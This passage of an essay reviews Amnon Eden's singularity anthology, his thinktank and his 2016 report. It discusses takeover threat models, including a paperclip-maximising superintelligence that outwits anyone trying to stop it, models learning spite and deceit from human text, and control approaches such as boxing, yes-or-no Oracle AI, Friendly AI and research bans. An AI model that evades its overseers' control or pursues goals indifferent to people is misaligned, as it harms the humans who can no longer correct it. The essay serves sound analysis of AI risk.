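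In a reply of only two short paragraphs, Vinge asked a better question. If the singularity is the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, what matters is how much computation and software that would take, and whether progress will get there. Progress could level off after passing the necessary level, or continue for decades without reaching it. Vinge offered no figure, and admitted that on the largest scales he had "only intuition and hope".

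### Reception and the claim to be first

Most of the praise for the book comes from endorsements. Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* has eight, all from March to June 2013, two of which predate publication. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey called the survey remarkably thorough but regretted that nobody had asked whether the self-improvement a singularity requires might be provably impossible, just as the halting problem is unsolvable. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop, so a similar theorem about self-improvement might rule out a universal method and leave an intelligence explosion possible.

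Springer's page quotes the hope of David Wood, chair of the London Futurists, for a rigorous new field of "Singularity Studies", but replaces with an ellipsis his remark that contributors often seemed to be "speaking right past each other". His full comments are on the editors' blog, also called *Singularity Hypotheses*. His complaint fits the exchange between Modis and Kurzweil, who were mostly measuring different things.

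Some of the blog's other reviewers had ties to the project. David Koepsell called the book "must reading" and four years later was running EncrypGen when Eden worked there. Ted Goertzel, a sociologist whose son Ben co-wrote one of the essays, gave it five stars on Amazon and accused many of the sceptics of demolishing straw men. Eden's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* quotes the review's title, "A significant advance in singularity scholarship", without naming the reviewer. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, recommended the book in 2016, though he found the arguments less interesting than the fact that serious people cared about them.

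Harold Linstone, editor of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, drafted a review of *Singularity Hypotheses* for his journal. He liked the sceptical part best and complained only that the book neglected some of the sharpest writing on the subject. Akop Nazaretyan's four-page review appeared in 2014 in *Minds and Machines*, a journal Eden had helped edit. Bayesian Investor, a blog with no evident connection to the editors, reviewed the book in an August 2013 post of the same name. The post called the papers on superhuman intelligence "of widely varying quality" and the discussions of machine ethics fairly good.

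In 2016 Eden called the volume the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence. It was probably not the first academic collection, because the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue in 2012 to the debate that Chalmers's essay had started, and the volume's overview chapter mentions it. Eden's claim is easier to defend if "collection" means a book, or if the journal's invited responses did not go through ordinary peer review.

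### The second volume and later criticism

On 18 May 2013, a month after the hardback came out, the editors invited essays for a second volume, *The Technological Singularity: A Pragmatic Perspective*. They wanted work on the consequences of a singularity and plausible routes to one, particularly from economics, business, history, politics and psychology.

No book appeared under that title, but in 2017 Springer published *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, edited by Vic Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong. Callaghan worked at Essex and sat on the board of Eden's thinktank, and Miller and Yampolskiy had written for the first volume. The main title and practical emphasis also match the 2013 call. The 2017 book is probably the planned sequel under new editors, though these similarities don't prove it.

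The first volume also gave later critics specific claims to attack. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, takes the form of his definition from it. He defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this will cause a break in human history. The quantity he uses is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves. He takes his minimum target, a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human, from Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel's essay.

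Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that such rapid growth would last. He argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas also become harder to find. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies spent vastly more on it. Energy, money and the size of atoms also impose limits. A single bottleneck can slow everything. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster.

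His last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. But the gains in chess and Go are linear only on a logarithmic rating scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad still has a stronger position than Modis, because he doesn't have to say where growth will stop, only show that advocates haven't given good enough reasons to expect it to continue.

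Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author have replied to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of AI systems doing AI research. By default, they assume that doubling the computing power available to these systems doubles the effective number of researchers. One critic objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. The co-author answered that copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, and that hiring more humans has diminishing returns too, because later recruits tend to be less able. The critic replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one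 person would share all that person's blind spots.

Much then depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Automated research can speed itself up if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. For linear programming, the field of Kurzweil's 82-year example, one estimate of r has a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

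## Sapience.org and its 2016 report on the singularity controversy

As an editor, Eden had mostly presented other people's arguments about the singularity. In January 2016 he set out his own views on AI risk in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, the first report of the thinktank now called Sapience.org. He wrote it to explain to policy makers which arguments on each side had merit.

### The thinktank

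Eden dates the thinktank to 2015, although the research behind its first report began with the conference tracks of 2009. In 2016 it was called Sapience Project and listed its address as London. Its charter was to anticipate the disruptive, lasting and possibly unintended effects of increasingly intelligent computers on the economy and society, and to distribute reports and strategies for limiting the harm.

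The board had eight members, including Eden, who knew several of the others from earlier work. James Moor had co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, David Pearce had co-written its overview, and Vic Callaghan was at Essex. The remaining members were Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand known for his work on Alan Turing; Steve Phelps of King's College London; Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival; and Tony Willson of Helmsman Services. The board had a lot of expertise in computing and philosophy but no obvious experience of government, which is a little odd for a body that wanted to advise policy makers.

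Eden almost certainly founded the thinktank, though his title is principal scientist. Austin's *intelligent ai capable of destroying* (2016), a newspaper article reposted on a blog, calls him the thinktank's "principal". He was the only board member who gave it as his affiliation, and he wrote or co-wrote both of the thinktank's technical reports that he lists.

According to its acknowledgements, the research for the 2016 report was self-funded, so no AI company or campaign group had paid for its conclusions, but the thinktank may also have had little money to continue. Eden described the report as the first in a series on the singularity, but Eden's publication list has no Part II. The only other Sapience.org report on the list is the 2024 study of currencies with Yaron Katzir, numbered STR 2024-2. The number could mean that it was the second report that year or the thinktank's second overall.

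### The case for having the debate

Eden thought the dispute over AI had become unusual because critics were attacking people for raising the subject at all. For example, an American thinktank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". In a post signed "Amnon" on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, he recalled that the singularity had barely been a fringe academic topic when *Singularity Hypotheses* came out. Three years later, he said, it was in every tabloid and the public was more confused than before. He worried that politicians would conclude there was nothing to discuss, leaving a "policy vacuum".

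As part of his case, Eden argued that experts disagreed much less than the headlines suggested about when human-level AI would arrive. He compared this to the public disputes over climate change and genetic engineering, but cited no survey of AI researchers. The comparison is also weak, because climate scientists agree about something they can already measure, while AI researchers were forecasting a technology that did not yet exist. Eden didn't need the claim, since a serious risk can deserve study even if nobody agrees on when it will arrive.

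He also took his case to the newspapers. Austin quoted his call for "expert risk analysis" to play a greater role in decisions by governments and corporations. But Austin also reported that Eden had warned the world was close to a point of no return, and the article soon turned to science fiction about robots destroying mankind. The report is more cautious about timing, calling it "entirely unclear" how much more intelligent machines would become in the near future.

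Eden drew eight conclusions:

- A singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.
- The word covers two very different scenarios, one about AI and the other about enhanced humans.
- Some supposed singularities are implausible, incoherent or not singular.
- The "singularities" of popular films are not scientific hypotheses.
- The risks of AI come from indifference, not malevolence.
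- The risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology.
- It is unclear what "artificial intelligence" means.
- The debate has barely begun.

### The three-part definition

Eden proposed his definition because critics had asked whether the word "singularity" meant anything coherent. He thought all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century shared the same three features.

Superintelligence, in this definition, is intelligence so far above the human level that IQ scores no longer measure it usefully. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or calculations per dollar. Discontinuity is a turning point after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue", in the words of the mathematician John von Neumann. This change might take a few hours or several decades.

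The acceleration condition is very easy to meet, since Eden allows almost any quantity to count. Discontinuity is harder to define. He compares it to a black hole's event horizon, which lets no light out, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. The comparison illustrates unpredictability well, but unpredictability is different from a break in history, because people can easily foresee some enormous changes and be completely surprised by minor ones.

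Eden applied the definition to the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, whose theory he considered a powerful argument against the singularity. Chaisson measures the complexity of a system by its energy rate density, the power flowing through it divided by its mass:

Φ = P / m

Chaisson measures complexity in watts per kilogram. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a human brain uses about 14, so by this measure the brain is roughly 70,000 times as complex. He applies the measure to galaxies, living things, societies and machines, and finds that complexity has grown at an accelerating rate. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity.

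Chaisson's position is slightly different. In his abstract on the editors' blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, he calls the approaching singularity "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities". Eden is inconsistent on this point, writing in one place that Chaisson rejects discontinuity and in another that he "underplays" it. An event can be routine in the history of the universe and still end human affairs as we know them, so Chaisson's account could meet all three conditions. He disputes instead that the singularity is unique. Eden had listed this among the unsettled questions of 2009, and the definition leaves it open.

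### AI or intelligence amplification

The volume's overview had distinguished a singularity of machines from one of enhanced humans. In 2016 Eden also contrasted them morally, writing that artificial superintelligence could, without precautions, become one of the greatest threats to human existence, while intelligence amplification might free our descendants from disease, ageing and hunger. He complained that journalists at *The Guardian* and *Ars Technica* had confused the two, leaving readers unable to tell whether a singularity meant a catastrophe or a triumph.

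He described the two scenarios as competitors in a race whose winner might decide between the best and worst outcomes in human history. Pearce had put the question as "Will our successors be our descendants?"

But Eden's own argument about indifference undermines this contrast. He writes that a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent to people whether it was artificial, posthuman or alien. If so, a victory for IA would not by itself protect anyone who remained unenhanced. He may have been more hopeful about posthumans because they would at least start out with human values, but the humans whose treatment of other species he gives as a warning had human values too.

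By 2026 AI was far ahead in this race. That September, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler's Hebrew article *The Sorcerer's Apprentice and the AI Race* (2026) described "An Alien Mind", an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki warned that we are approaching systems smarter than us in important fields, including scientific research, software development and AI development itself. No method of enhancing the human brain has produced anything close to that.

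### Indifference and the comparison with other technologies

Eden dismissed the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films because it requires a machine to develop hatred for no reason. He thought it much more likely that a superintelligence would not care about us. We keep pigs in cramped cages because we like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. In his view, a wider gap in intelligence brings greater indifference, so superintelligent beings might destroy a city as readily as we destroy an anthill to build a motorway.

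These examples show that intelligence allows a species to ignore the welfare of others, but not that it makes a species want to. People pamper dogs but raise pigs for food, and this is hardly because pigs are less intelligent. Eden's other example, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is better. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclip factories, because its goal doesn't include sparing anyone. Here the harm comes from the goal, and the intelligence makes the machine effective at pursuing it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses a recent version called "cognitive indifference", in which a superintelligence optimizes the planet's resources without regard for humanity's existence.

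Eden's confidence that machines won't acquire human traits now looks less justified. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of spite and deceit, so a model could pick up these traits without anyone intending it. That is one possible way a machine could become hostile, though it doesn't make the *Terminator* plot likely.

He also stretches the word "indifference" to cover a well-meaning machine that misunderstands what people value and decides, for instance, to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs. Such a machine isn't indifferent, because its makers have given it concern for people. They would need to correct its idea of a good life.

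Eden then argues that AI risk is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology. Treaties restrict the production of weapons-grade nuclear material. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain genetic engineering experiments and drew up safety guidelines so that other research could continue. Isaac Asimov observed that every tool needs safeguards, from the handle of a hammer to the device that cuts off the current before it electrocutes someone.

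The two conclusions are compatible up to a point. A nuclear reactor is also indifferent to people, and they can demand a containment building without believing that the reactor is hostile. This is a good answer to critics who regarded concern about AI as superstition.

However, the dangers differ in how they arise. Many of the examples in Eden's comparison involve malevolent people misusing technology, such as terrorists or dictators obtaining autonomous weapons. The paperclip machine is dangerous even if nobody misuses it, because it pursues the goal it was built with and may be able to outwit anyone who tries to stop it, which no reactor can do. Eden acknowledges this problem, writing that it is "difficult if not impossible" to control agents more intelligent than their makers. The comparison therefore supports having safeguards for AI but gives little reason to think that the usual ones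 will work.

Eden's preferred story was *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Shwartz Altshuler also used for her title ten years later. An apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The broom isn't malicious and the apprentice is only careless, so the story suits both of Eden's conclusions. But in Goethe's version the old sorcerer comes home and breaks the spell, whereas there might be nobody powerful enough to stop a superintelligence.

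### Whether AI can be controlled

Eden left three questions open. The first is about control. The others are whether AI or IA will win the race and whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

Eden was sceptical of Friendly AI, which aims to build human values into a system's design and is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People disagree deeply about morality. Some think it requires an equal distribution of wealth, and others, in Eden's example, want an "oppressive global caliphate". He concluded that Friendly AI seems to need an objective theory of morality or a universal idea of the good.

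This standard is too high. Countries with deep moral disagreements still make laws that most people can live with, and designers could aim for something narrower than perfect morality, such as a machine that accepts correction. Eden himself names freedom, autonomy and self-expression as core human values that an AI must respect. His objection is more convincing against giving a machine one complete and permanent moral code.

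His next argument came from formal methods, the field of his work on LePUS. He wrote that it follows from them that it is "largely impossible to guarantee that a particular program implements a desired ...", even one that is exactly defined. As stated, this is wrong because, as with the halting problem, the lack of a universal method doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating system kernel, matches its specification.

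A better version of the argument applies to modern AI. The seL4 team had a precise specification and about 8,700 lines of code that people had written and could read. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has an exact specification of "friendly". Writing that specification may be the hardest part, and Eden assumed for the sake of argument that this problem was solved.

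Eden also considered confining an AI to sealed hardware or a simulated world, but noted Vinge's doubts that this would contain a much faster mind. He was more hopeful about an "Oracle AI" that could answer only yes or no. This restriction would greatly reduce what the system could do, but would also make it less useful, since getting a single page of text out of it could take thousands of questions. Developers now instead sell systems that write at length, run programs and act on a user's behalf.

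He connected control to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get a desired result from people who have private information and interests of their own. An AI might similarly have information about its aims that its makers lack. Eden did not develop the idea, but he raised the related problem that even a foolproof method of control would have to be enforced worldwide, and he argued that governments and companies would be tempted to loosen it to gain an advantage over their rivals.

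In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested banning the research altogether. Eden argued that a ban probably wouldn't stop it, because independent programmers and private laboratories would carry on in secret, and their unmonitored experiments would be more dangerous than open research.

This is hard to reconcile with his praise for Asilomar, whose moratorium he calls effective and universally observed. He could reply that the biologists gave up only certain experiments for a limited time, while a ban on AI would mean giving up enormous profits and military advantages indefinitely. That distinction is fair, but it is an argument only against broad and permanent bans.

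The argument also depends on how easy the research is to hide. The argument was more plausible in 2016, when a small group could do leading work with modest equipment. Training the strongest models now takes huge data centres full of specialized chips, which are hard to conceal. Inspectors could probably detect a large violation, but they might miss small teams looking for ways to train powerful models with less computing power. Even a ban that only slowed progress could be worthwhile, unless the secret work was reckless enough to cancel out the benefit. Eden didn't try to estimate either effect.

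The question of control has become more pressing since he asked it. He thought an agent would be especially hard to control if it learned to modify itself. According to Shwartz Altshuler, Pachocki's warning concerns systems that would help develop the next generations of AI. Researchers have better techniques for training and monitoring models than they had in 2016, but they still have no method that guarantees control.

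### Measuring machine intelligence

Eden asked his question about measurement in response to critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who doubted that AI had made real breakthroughs. They saw each new ability as a minor application of existing technology and thought the systems were still narrow and brittle.

Part of the difficulty was that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" kept changing. Textbooks defined the field by problems that looked hard but solvable, and people stopped being impressed once machines had solved them. This happened with chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to tell people from programs, which programs eventually found easier to read than people did. IQ tests didn't help either, because they don't measure creativity or social skill even in humans, let alone the abilities of other animals.

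The most general measure that Eden discussed was Universal Intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected performance in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers all computable environments, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. A chess program does well in one environment and badly in almost all the others, so its total is low.

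Eden liked the measure because he thought it allowed the same agent to be intelligent in one environment and not in another. That is true of V but not of the total, which combines every environment into a single number. He was right that the measure is hard to use, because no program can calculate K in general and researchers can only approximate it.

The critics' objection is weaker now. A single language model can write software, translate and solve problems in physics, so "narrow" is no longer a fair description. Researchers mostly track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that can show that a new system does better than an old one at those tasks. Benchmarks don't provide the single scale Eden wanted, and they can't measure how far a system is from superintelligence.

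### Talks and later work

Two months before the report, on 12 November 2015, Eden gave his lecture "The Imminent, The (Im-)possible, and the Irreversible" at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The title suggests that he was sorting the effects of AI by how soon they would come, whether they could happen and whether anyone could undo them. He raised the last concern again in his newspaper warning about a point of no return.

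Later in 2016 Eden spoke about the controversy to the London Futurists, where his topics included "Luddites, Philistines, and Starry-Eyed: The War over Killer Robots". He wanted a calmer debate, but his own language about his opponents was sometimes heated. The report concludes that the issues are too important to leave to academics and experts, or to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines", a list that seems to exclude almost everyone.

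Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, joined him on stage. In a chapter that discusses Hawking's warnings about AI, Bishop argues that computers will probably never reproduce all human mental abilities but may still threaten humanity's existence. If that is right, policy makers can reject the singularity and still have good reason to worry about AI. This is easy to miss in Eden's report, which defends concern about AI largely by defending the idea of a singularity.

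Eden's publication list has nothing dated after 2016 under artificial intelligence or superintelligence, but he has added an Essays section to his website.
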